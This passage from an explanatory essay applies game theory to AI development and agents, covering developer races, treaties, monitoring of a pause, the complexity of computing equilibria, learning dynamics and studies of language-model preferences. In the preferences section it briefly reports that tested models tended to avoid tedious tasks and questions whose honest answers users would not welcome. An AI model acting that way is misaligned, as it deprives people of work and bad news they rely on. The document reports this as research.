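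The folk theorem allows patient players in a repeated game to sustain full restraint among any number of developers. Barrett objects that the players can always renegotiate. Suppose one of the six developers cheats, then offers to make amends by being the only one to hold back for a round. The other five would get 1 each in that round, but 3.5 each if they forgave the cheat immediately. They would rather forgive, and a developer that expects this has little reason not to cheat. With only three developers, the other two would get 1 each by punishing the cheat and 0.5 each by forgiving it, so the threat of punishment is credible, and the largest agreement that can be sustained again has three members.

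Real treaties are much larger than the model predicts. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries. Their size is weak evidence against the model, because a treaty can attract many members by requiring little of them. Barrett cites political scientists who argued in 1996 that countries comply with most treaties because those treaties require little.

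### Penalties, participation clauses and side payments

Once three developers have signed, a developer's payoff is always 1.5 higher if it stays out than if it joins. A penalty above 1.5 on every outsider would therefore bring in all six. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, and nearly every country has joined. The members have to be willing to impose the penalty, though, and refusing to trade usually hurts them too.

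Under a *minimum-participation clause*, an agreement takes effect only when enough players have signed. If six must sign, a developer that refuses gets 0 instead of 5, so all six should sign. But if one refuses, the other five could get 2.5 each by making a new agreement without it, and a developer may refuse because it expects them to do so. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, which suggests to him that the clauses mainly help countries to coordinate.

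Members can also pay outsiders to join. A fourth developer loses 1.5 by joining, but each of the first three gains 1. If each of the three pays it 0.6, all four are better off. But each payer then has a total payoff of 0.9 and could get 3 by leaving, so the payments work only if something else keeps the payers in the agreement.

Another kind of side payment is to promise the loser part of the prize. In the model of *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), where pairs of developers make deals to share intellectual property and check on each other, being first beats being second only if the prize is worth more than

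I/((1 − 2S)π),

where I is the investment, S is the runner-up's share and π is the chance that the AI is safe. Raising the runner-up's share from 10% to 40% makes this threshold four times as high.

### Monitoring a pause

All these arrangements require members to know whether the others are keeping their promises. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how much monitoring two countries would need during a 36-month pause in frontier AI development. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one resumes development without being caught, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it resumes too, and both get 1.0. A country that cheats therefore expects 3.2 − 2.2q, where q is the probability that its rival catches it in time, so cheating is worse than pausing if q is above 32%.

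The probability q of detecting cheating in time depends on how long the cheat needs to catch up. If monitoring would detect cheating m times a month on average and the cheat needs w months, then q = 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, the country that is behind needs 12 months at the start of the pause, so m has to be about 0.032. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, or 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 from racing.

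But both countries keep installing computers during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts 18 months into the pause needs 7.1 months to catch up, and one that starts after 24 months needs 5.7. The shorter this time is, the more monitoring the countries need, and after 18.9 months in the example, the cost of monitoring cancels out everything they gain from the agreement. If both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. An agreement is impossible from the start if the cost of monitoring doubles, or if the country that is behind has as much computing power as the leader, because it can then catch up in 4.4 months.

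A 32% detection rate deters a rival only if the rival calculates as Gan assumes. A country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping detection, which a cautious government might find unacceptable. The speed of the response also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an agreement may be more stable if both sides can leave it quickly, since the first to leave then gains less of a head start.

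Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually makes a race more dangerous, while in Gan's model it makes a pause possible. The results differ because a team in a race can respond to a close rival only by cutting safety, whereas a country in an agreement can threaten to resume development if it catches the other cheating.

### The White House accord and Anthropic's pause commitment

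On September 29, 2026, the White House announced a safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On December 3, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so it lacks the kind of penalty that would bring all six developers into a burdensome agreement.

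All six companies joined anyway, probably because the accord requires much less than a pause. If a safety measure costs a company 0.8 and gives it a benefit of 1, the company gains by taking it whatever the others do. Hiring an auditor doesn't oblige a company to hold back a model, so we can't infer much from the full membership about whether the six would agree to hold one back. The auditors could still make a later, stricter agreement easier to reach. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring added about a year to the pause. But the auditors would cover only these six companies and none of their Chinese competitors.

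Anthropic's experience with its safety policy fits the model more closely. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause development if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, citing "a collective action problem". The policy argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

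In the example with six developers, a developer that holds back alone gets −1.5, so we would expect it to keep such a promise only while doing so requires little sacrifice. In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) reports that it could manage its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own, but that the stronger ones it had planned for later might be impossible without collective action. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that since the policy's second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

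The new policy contains conditional promises instead. Anthropic will delay development if necessary while it has a clear lead. In the race model, too, the leading team can be safer when its lead is large. Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models is containing catastrophic risk. This second promise resembles a minimum-participation clause. If all six developers were keeping it, one that broke it would release the others and end up with 0 instead of 3.5. But they could also all wait for one another forever, and a single secretive developer would release them all. If Anthropic had an independent 90% chance of getting strong evidence about each of five careful rivals, it would have evidence about all five only 59% of the time.

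Williams and Freund see drawbacks in the change. An actual pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved others to act, and other companies may now weaken their own policies. They still conclude that openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping one that Anthropic wouldn't have followed. The six-developer example supports their worry only if other companies' restraint depended on Anthropic's, as it would in an agreement among three developers, where one departure ends it. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's first one, so Anthropic clearly had some influence, but copying a framework is much easier than pausing.

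### How much depends on the assumed payoffs

Critics can object that these results follow from payoffs the modellers chose. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner, and at the highest enmity in their model, losing is as bad for a team as a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assume a single winner, but they allow a catastrophe to harm a state more than a safe win would benefit it. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe causes a loss of C.

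We can see what this changes by simplifying their model so that the two states are equally capable and one that races against a paused rival always wins. If the loser gets nothing (W = 1), each state expects 0.5 when both pause. A state that races alone expects 0.85 − 0.15C, so racing alone is better only if C is below about 2.3. If the loser gets half as much as the winner, each state expects 0.75 when both pause, and racing alone is better only if C is below about 0.7. When C is above these thresholds, each state prefers to do what the other does, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a problem of trust with two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race.

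In their full model, Roussel and colleagues also find conditions under which both states pause whatever the other does, and others under which the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up. Racing is hardest to avoid when the states are about equally capable. Roussel and colleagues accept that the scope for a moratorium looks limited now, but argue that it is growing because experts, governments and the public increasingly see a loss of control as very costly. That scope depends on how costly the governments themselves believe a loss of control would be, and opinion polls are only indirect evidence of that.

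Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. His result also depends on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In his calibration, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after the pause ends. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains much less by cheating than he assumes.

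Under most of these changes, making second place better still reduces the pressure to race, whether a model represents this as lower enmity, a smaller advantage for the winner or a larger share for the runner-up.

The prediction that only small agreements are stable is less secure. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, note that economists had drawn it from particular examples with assumed formulas. In the example of the six developers, each one's restraint adds the same benefit. Suppose instead that one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, so restraint is worth 6 to each developer if all six hold back and nothing otherwise. If all six sign, each gets 3.5, and one that left would get 0, so the full agreement is stable without penalties.

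This second game is closer to the situation Anthropic describes when it argues that the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Members of an agreement would not want to free-ride, but each would need to be confident that the other five were holding back, so monitoring would help them more than fines. They would also be more vulnerable to newcomers, because a seventh developer that refused to join would make the restraint of the other six worthless.

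## Computing, learning and choosing among equilibria

When one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, six developers can settle on all holding back or on none holding back, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The theory doesn't predict which one will occur or explain how the developers would reach it. Players could calculate an equilibrium in advance or find one by trial and error, but either method can fail.

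### Why equilibria can be hard to compute

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof doesn't give a quick way to find one. In a two-player game, simple algebra gives the probability of each strategy once we know which strategies each player uses, but finding those strategies is slow. If each player has 30 strategies, there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations to try. Cleverer methods skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every game.

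Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but that label applies to problems that might have no solution. An equilibrium always exists, so Christos Papadimitriou defined a separate class, PPAD, for problems like this. The standard problem in the class is like a maze of one-way corridors in which every room has at most one entrance and one exit. You start in a room with an exit and no entrance. You can never return to a room, because it would need another entrance, so you must eventually reach a dead end. You can compute the next room with a short program, but you have no map. If the maze has 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, walking to the dead end at a billion rooms a second could take 40 trillion years. Nobody has found a shortcut that works for all such mazes.

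In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, meaning that the problem belongs to PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that for any maze, we can construct a game whose equilibrium probabilities carry out the steps of the program that describes the maze. Finding an equilibrium of that game also finds a dead end in the maze. The first proof needed games with four players. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), other proofs soon covered three players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then extended the result to two.

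Accepting an approximate equilibrium helps less than we might hope. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that, when payoffs run from 0 to 1, the best fast method for two players guarantees only that neither could gain more than about 0.31 by switching. They proved that, under a common assumption about how hard the mazes are, no fast method can guarantee a fixed bound below 1 for every number of players. A bound of 1 is worthless because every outcome meets it. Recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude report refutations of a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. Deng and colleagues note that the reported time savings are too small to directly contradict their own assumption.

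Two-player zero-sum games are much easier to solve. Suppose a fraudster earns $3 from a fake in listing A or $1 from a fake in listing B, unless the marketplace inspects that listing, and the marketplace loses whatever the fraudster earns. If the marketplace inspects A with probability p and B otherwise, it loses an average of 3(1 − p) to a fake in A and p to a fake in B. The larger of these is smallest when p = 3/4, which gives an average loss of $0.75. Similarly, the fraudster can guarantee itself an average of $0.75 by putting the fake in A a quarter of the time. Each side can solve its own linear program quickly, without guessing what the other will do. In other games, a player's equilibrium probabilities depend on what would make the other player indifferent, so the two calculations can't be separated.

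A linear program can also find a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow private recommendations, if the game is small enough to write out as a table. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a reasonably precise correlated equilibrium can be PPAD-complete too when the strategies are too numerous to list, for example when each of two players chooses a hundred numbers between 0 and 1. Language-model agents are closer to this second case, because they choose among more messages than anybody could list.

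All these results concern the hardest games of each size, and the games agents actually play may be easier. Still, Scott Aaronson reasonably argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that if the existence of equilibria is relevant to debates about free markets, so is the difficulty of finding them.

### Learning that never settles

Economists often answer that players don't need to calculate an equilibrium because they will get there with experience. The *replicator equation* is a standard model of such learning:

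dxₖ/dt = xₖ · [(Ax)ₖ − x·Ax].

Here xₖ is the share of a population that uses strategy k, or the probability that a single learner plays it. A is the payoff table, (Ax)ₖ is strategy k's average payoff against the current population, and x·Ax is the average payoff across the whole population. Strategies that earn more than this average become more common, and those that earn less become rarer.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the equation becomes

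dR/dt = R(S − P), dP/dt = P(R − S), dS/dt = S(P − R).

Suppose 60% of the population plays rock, and paper and scissors are each played by 20%. Paper spreads at a rate of 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.08, and scissors declines at the same rate. Paper eventually reaches 60%, which makes scissors the best choice. Scissors then reaches 60%, rock recovers, and the population returns to its original mix.

The only equilibrium is one-third each, and the population can never reach it because the product R × P × S never changes. The product is constant because the three proportional growth rates, S − P, R − S and P − R, add up to zero. It starts at 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, but at the equilibrium it would be about 0.037.

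Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, proved that in every zero-sum game of this evolutionary kind that has an equilibrium using all the strategies, the population returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, from almost any start. No continuous measure of progress can therefore keep rising, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) points out. The average over time does approach the equilibrium, a result that *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) extends to a wider class of games. But even if an agent's average play is close to the equilibrium, an opponent can exploit it by noticing that it plays rock for long stretches.

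Other learning rules might do better, but agents with different operators have to learn without knowing each other's payoffs. Ana's agent can adjust to what Ben's agent does, but not to Ben's payoffs. Economists call learning *uncoupled* if each player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoff functions. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) showed that no uncoupled dynamics are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even when the game has only one.

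Their result does not rule out reaching an equilibrium when players experiment at random and remember a little. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), they proved that such players need to remember only the last two rounds to reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. The players in effect search until they find a combination of actions that nobody wants to leave, which can take a very long time when there are many players.

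Even when players know everything about a game, some rules for changing strategies can't reliably bring them to an equilibrium. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem, published in 2023, about rules that move players smoothly from their current strategies to new ones, without randomness or memory. In some games, no such rule can both lead players to an equilibrium from every starting point and keep them at any equilibrium they reach. The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. The space of all strategies has no hole but the loop does, and we can't shrink a solid shape onto a ring without tearing it. In a family of similar games, no such rule converges in this sense even to approximate equilibria, for errors of up to about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

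In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out two limits to the theorem. The game used in the main proof depends on numerical coincidences that almost no game has, and the proof needs a strong definition of convergence. In other games, a simple rule works: pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But even the first step requires computing the equilibrium, which is itself a hard problem. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule guaranteed to reach equilibrium has steps that are too hard to compute, unless all PPAD problems turn out to be easy. They also show that the usual kind of proof probably can't establish this conjecture.

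Some researchers try to predict the cycles instead. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that players who always respond to one another's past play can cycle through six outcomes without ever reaching equilibrium. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) identifies cycles that learners will stay in once they get close to them. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) describes a proposal to treat such long-run behaviour, instead of the Nash equilibrium, as the meaning of a game.

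### What low regret guarantees

Learners can reliably reach something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned per round with the best single action, if everybody else had played as they did:

Regretᵢ = maxₐ (1/T) · Σₜ [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t)) − uᵢ(s(t))],

where s(t) is what everybody played in round t and s₋ᵢ(t) is what the others played. Suppose an opponent plays rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times. Always playing paper would have won 50 rounds and lost 20, for a total of 30. An agent that earned 10 has a regret of (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2. Several simple learning methods push regret towards zero against any opponent, without knowing anybody else's payoffs.

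A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution p over joint actions such that no player expects to gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing its recommendation. For every player i and action a,

Σₛ p(s) · [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0.

If p(s) is the share of rounds in which the players chose combination s, the largest value of the left side equals player i's regret. So when every player's regret approaches zero, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This guarantee covers only the record as a whole. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) shows that play can keep cycling from round to round while the record approaches that set.

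The guarantee also allows some foolish behaviour. Suppose a signal assigns both players in rock-paper-scissors the same move, chosen uniformly at random. They always tie, and any fixed move would also average 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet a player assigned rock knows that the other will also play rock, and could win by playing paper. To rule this out, a learner needs low *swap regret*, which compares its results with what it would have earned by consistently replacing one action with another, such as playing paper whenever it chose rock. If every learner has low swap regret, their play leads to ordinary correlated equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues note that low swap regret can also make price collusion less likely.

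Low regret isn't always good for the operators either. In Ana and Ben's book swap, keeping gives an agent a payoff at least 1 higher than sending, whatever the other agent does. An agent that sends in 10% of rounds therefore has a regret of at least 0.1, and two agents that eliminate their regret will almost always keep their books. Regret is calculated with the other agent's moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for the retaliation that can make sending worthwhile in repeated play.

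### Training against a growing population

An agent that learns against one opponent may learn only how to beat that opponent. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a method that trains agents against a population of opponents. A *policy* is a complete rule for acting, such as a trained neural network.

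1. Start with one policy for each player, for example one that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against one another and put their average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve the table, which gives each player a mixture of its policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy that does as well as possible against the others' mixtures.
5. Add the new policies to the population and go back to step 2.

Suppose the population in rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock. The best response is paper, which beats rock, so the solution of the two-policy table is to play only paper. The next best response is scissors. The table now has all three policies, its solution is to play each one-third of the time, and no new policy can improve on that.

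The choice of method in step 3 matters a great deal. If each new policy trains only against the latest one, training on rock-paper-scissors cycles through the three moves forever. Training against an equal mixture of all earlier policies gives fictitious play, which Shapley showed can also cycle. Lanctot and colleagues also gave every policy at least a small chance of being an opponent, so that new policies wouldn't prepare only for one equilibrium. The table becomes unwieldy with many players, since two players with 20 policies each need 400 entries and five need 3.2 million. In games that aren't zero-sum, finding a Nash equilibrium of the table is PPAD-complete.

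Researchers have mostly extended PSRO instead of replacing it. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) surveys versions that train several policies in parallel, store a population of policies in one network, or handle teams. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play needed for training. With language models, developers often use *self-play*, in which a model learns by playing copies of itself. Hao and colleagues describe SPIRAL, a system in which self-play also improved general problem-solving. But a model that plays only its latest copy could, in principle, end up cycling, like the policies above.

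A larger change is to have a language model write the new policy as ordinary code. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro for 20 rounds of the procedure. It tested the results in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, most of which have patterns an opponent can exploit.

| Method | Average winnings | Loss to the most successful opponent |
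| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, revised after losing | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Code, improved by an evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Standard PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| A language model that predicts the opponent's next move | 193.2 | 67.2 |

Choosing at random with equal odds, which is an equilibrium strategy, would average 0 in both columns. It is the safest way to play, but it is poor at beating weak opponents. Hennes and colleagues give a similar explanation for the evolutionary search, which concentrates on not losing to strong policies as weak ones drop out of the mixture.

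### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Suppose two companies' agents can each adopt a new booking system or stay with the old one. The new one is worth 4 to each if both adopt it and nothing to an agent that adopts it alone. The old one is worth 3 whatever the other agent does.

| | Second agent adopts | Second agent stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First agent adopts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent stays** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

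Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It is an equilibrium for both agents to adopt, and another for both to stay. Both agents prefer the one where they adopt, but adopting is worth 4p if the other adopts with probability p, so an agent should adopt only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will.

Learning doesn't necessarily lead to the better equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, a population in which 80% adopt moves towards everybody adopting, and one in which 70% adopt moves towards nobody adopting. The six developers face a similar threshold. Holding back takes 2.5 off a developer's payoff and adds 6 if all the others hold back too, so a developer needs to be about 42% sure that all five will for holding back to be worthwhile. If the five decide independently, this means being about 84% sure of each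 one.

Agents trained separately can do well in training but badly when they meet. Suppose every company trains its agent against copies of itself, and 60% of the agents learn to adopt. In training, these agents always get 4 and the rest always get 3. When they meet agents from other companies, those that adopt average 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, less than they would get by staying. Lanctot and colleagues describe the underlying problem as overfitting, in which agents that learn together come to rely on one another's habits. They introduced a measure of it, *joint-policy correlation*, and found that the problem was worse when agents could see less of their surroundings. Training against a varied population helps, but only if it includes the kind of partner the agent will later meet.

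### An evolutionary rule for language-model agents

In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination* (2026), J. de Curtò and I. de Zarzà tested language-model agents that learn partly by imitation. Forty agents on a network played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 50 steps, with the same payoffs as the book swap (5, 3, 1 and 0). Each agent's tendency to cooperate depended on its own past results, on a language model's advice, and on its neighbours' success. An agent with payoff πₒ imitated a neighbour with payoff π_z with probability

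1/(1 + e^(−κ(π_z − πₒ))),

where a larger κ makes agents respond more strongly to differences in payoff. At step 30, the researchers forced 15% of the agents to defect.

With the imitation rule, cooperation peaked at 80%, and the group recovered from the forced defections within 8 steps. When the language model alone decided how each agent changed, cooperation peaked at 55% and didn't respond to the forced defections. Over ten repetitions, the groups with the imitation rule kept adapting in nine, and the groups without it became static in all ten.

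Although defecting is dominant in each game, cooperation can survive here because agents copy neighbours who meet different partners. A cooperator with six cooperating neighbours earns 18, while a defector with two cooperating neighbours and four defecting ones earns 14. But a defector among six cooperators earns 30, so the result depends on how the network groups the agents. It also depends on their initial tendency to cooperate. In runs without forced defections, groups whose average tendency began below about 0.35 ended up with little cooperation, while those that began above it ended up with a lot.

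The experiment is better evidence about the imitation rule than about language models, because De Curtò and de Zarzà wrote the rule into the software rather than letting the agents choose how to learn. The language model's advice did raise cooperation by 10 percentage points over the best comparable system without a language model. Most deployed agents update by their own reasoning, so they would presumably behave more like the groups that became static.

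### Equilibrium as a standard for designers

A defender of equilibrium can accept all this and still use equilibrium as a standard for designing systems rather than as a forecast. Checking whether agents are in equilibrium is much easier than finding an equilibrium. If two agents each have 1,000 strategies, a designer who knows the payoff table and the agents' current mixed strategies needs to check only 1,000 alternatives for each agent. If an agent could gain a lot by switching to one of them, it may learn to exploit the system.

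Designers can also change the payoffs so that good behaviour is an equilibrium. In a public goods game where a player loses 0.6 on every token it contributes, a bonus of more than 0.6 per token makes contributing the best choice whatever the others do. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed a related bonus for language models that work on a task in sequence, based on both the model's own contribution and the final result. Under their assumptions, making a real effort is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Models trained with these rewards did better together than single models or models combined in other ways.

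*From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025) describes another such system, ECON, in which each model responds to its beliefs about what the others will do, without exchanging messages. ECON scored 11.2% higher on average than earlier multi-model methods across six benchmarks and used 21.4% less computation. Benchmark scores don't show that the models were in equilibrium, however. Showing that would require measuring how much each model could gain by changing its behaviour.

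The reply is most useful to someone who controls the rules, such as a marketplace that can require a deposit, and much less useful to a single operator. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its payoff even if the opponent plays badly. But in the stag hunt, an agent that plays its part in the better equilibrium gets nothing if its partner is playing the other one.

Checking for equilibrium doesn't always remove that risk, because both outcomes of the stag hunt are equilibria. The designer could instead offer 3.5 to any agent that adopts the new system alone, which would make adopting the dominant strategy. If both agents adopt in response, the designer never has to pay.

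## Where the early theory of rational choice fits AI agents badly

A designer who offers a payment to any agent that adopts a new booking system assumes that the agent's choices will follow the payoffs. The standard justification for this assumption is expected-utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1947 that anyone whose preferences are consistent in a few specific ways will act as if maximising an average payoff. Critics soon objected that people's preferences aren't consistent in those ways, and researchers have begun testing whether AI agents' preferences are.

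### What the axioms prove

The argument starts from preferences between gambles and derives the numbers from them. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the conditions, or axioms, in their modern form:

- **Completeness:** the agent can rank any two gambles, ties included.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a gamble between A and C if A is likely enough, and will keep B if C is likely enough.
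- **Independence:** mixing the same chance of C into both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it had a utility for every outcome and always picked the gamble with the highest expected utility, whether or not it calculates any utilities. Suppose Ana's agent ranks selling her bicycle for $100 above selling it for $80, and both above no sale. We can set the utility of $100 at 1 and the utility of no sale at 0. The axioms guarantee that the agent is indifferent between a certain $80 and some gamble between $100 and no sale. If that gamble has a 70% chance of $100, the utility of $80 is 0.7. Independence lets us replace the $80 with this gamble wherever it appears. An even chance of $80 or $100 is then as good as an 85% chance of $100, so the agent has to prefer it to an 80% chance of $100.

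### The early critics

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that lead many people to break the independence axiom.

| | First option | Second option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Choice 1** | A: 100 million francs for certain | B: 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| **Choice 2** | C: 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing | D: 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing |

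Many people choose A and D. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing A means that 0.11 × u(100 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(500 million), and choosing D means the opposite, so no utility function fits both choices. Allais thought the choices were reasonable because certainty is worth something in itself. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that Isaac Levi explained these choices in 1986 by giving up the completeness axiom and keeping the independence axiom.

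Herbert Simon objected in 1955 that the theory requires more information and ability to calculate than any real chooser has. In his alternative, a chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough, raising the standard if good options are easy to find and lowering it if they are rare. Following this rule, Ana's agent might sell to the first buyer who offered at least $80, without estimating what every later buyer might pay.

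In 1954 Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, limited his own theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions that leave most things out. Taken literally, the theory requires a person to choose once among plans for an entire life, after considering every possible state of the world, and Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic this way. He also doubted that anyone could give exact rules for choosing a good small world.

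The mathematician Norbert Wiener attacked game theory in *Cybernetics* (1948), arguing that games with many players usually have no definite result because the players form coalitions that end in "a welter of betrayal, turncoatism, and deception". The three research agents that keep changing partners are a small example. He also called game theory's perfectly intelligent and ruthless player a distortion of the facts. In the markets he saw, clever people made their living from other people's predictable mistakes.

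### Stable preferences

An agent must have fairly stable preferences before a payoff table can describe them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They described two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They used 500 outcomes and put each question in both orders. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the following formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

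P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 69% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, preferences among three sampled outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

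These models never had to act on their answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose, and also found fewer cycles in more capable models. The models tended to avoid tedious work, such as sorting lists, and questions whose honest answers the user wouldn't welcome. Such an agent would be a problem for an operator who needs to hear bad news, even if its preferences were perfectly consistent.

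Preferences about time fit the usual models less well. The discount factor in a Markov game shrinks payoffs at a constant rate. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, and this curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose an agent divides a payoff t months away by 1 + t. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which it values at only $750. But it values $1,000 in 12 months at $77 and $1,500 in 13 months at $107, so it plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $1,000 once the 12 months have passed. An agent with a constant discount factor never reverses its choice in this way, but one with a hyperbolic curve might sincerely agree to cooperate next year and then defect.

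It is also doubtful that a model's stated preferences work as incentives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) ranked outcomes by the stated preferences of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used to build them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They were told that if they won, a sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance, but they preferred work written after an appeal to try hard 76.8% of the time.

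The models wrote worse when the prize would fund something harmful, although they might not have believed the sponsor was real. The agents in *CoopEval* responded to payoffs because they had been instructed to maximise points. A designer who wants to influence an agent should therefore probably offer it whatever it has been instructed to pursue, rather than what it says it likes.

### Consistent choices

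Utilities that fit one set of a model's choices may not predict its other choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote seven versions of each statement, from least to most desirable, and had models choose 20 times between each version and each of 30 other statements. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. On average, the models met this condition in 59.5% of the pairings.

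| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The models could identify the better version, because they chose it 97% of the time when they compared two directly. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't come from scale, since the full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini.

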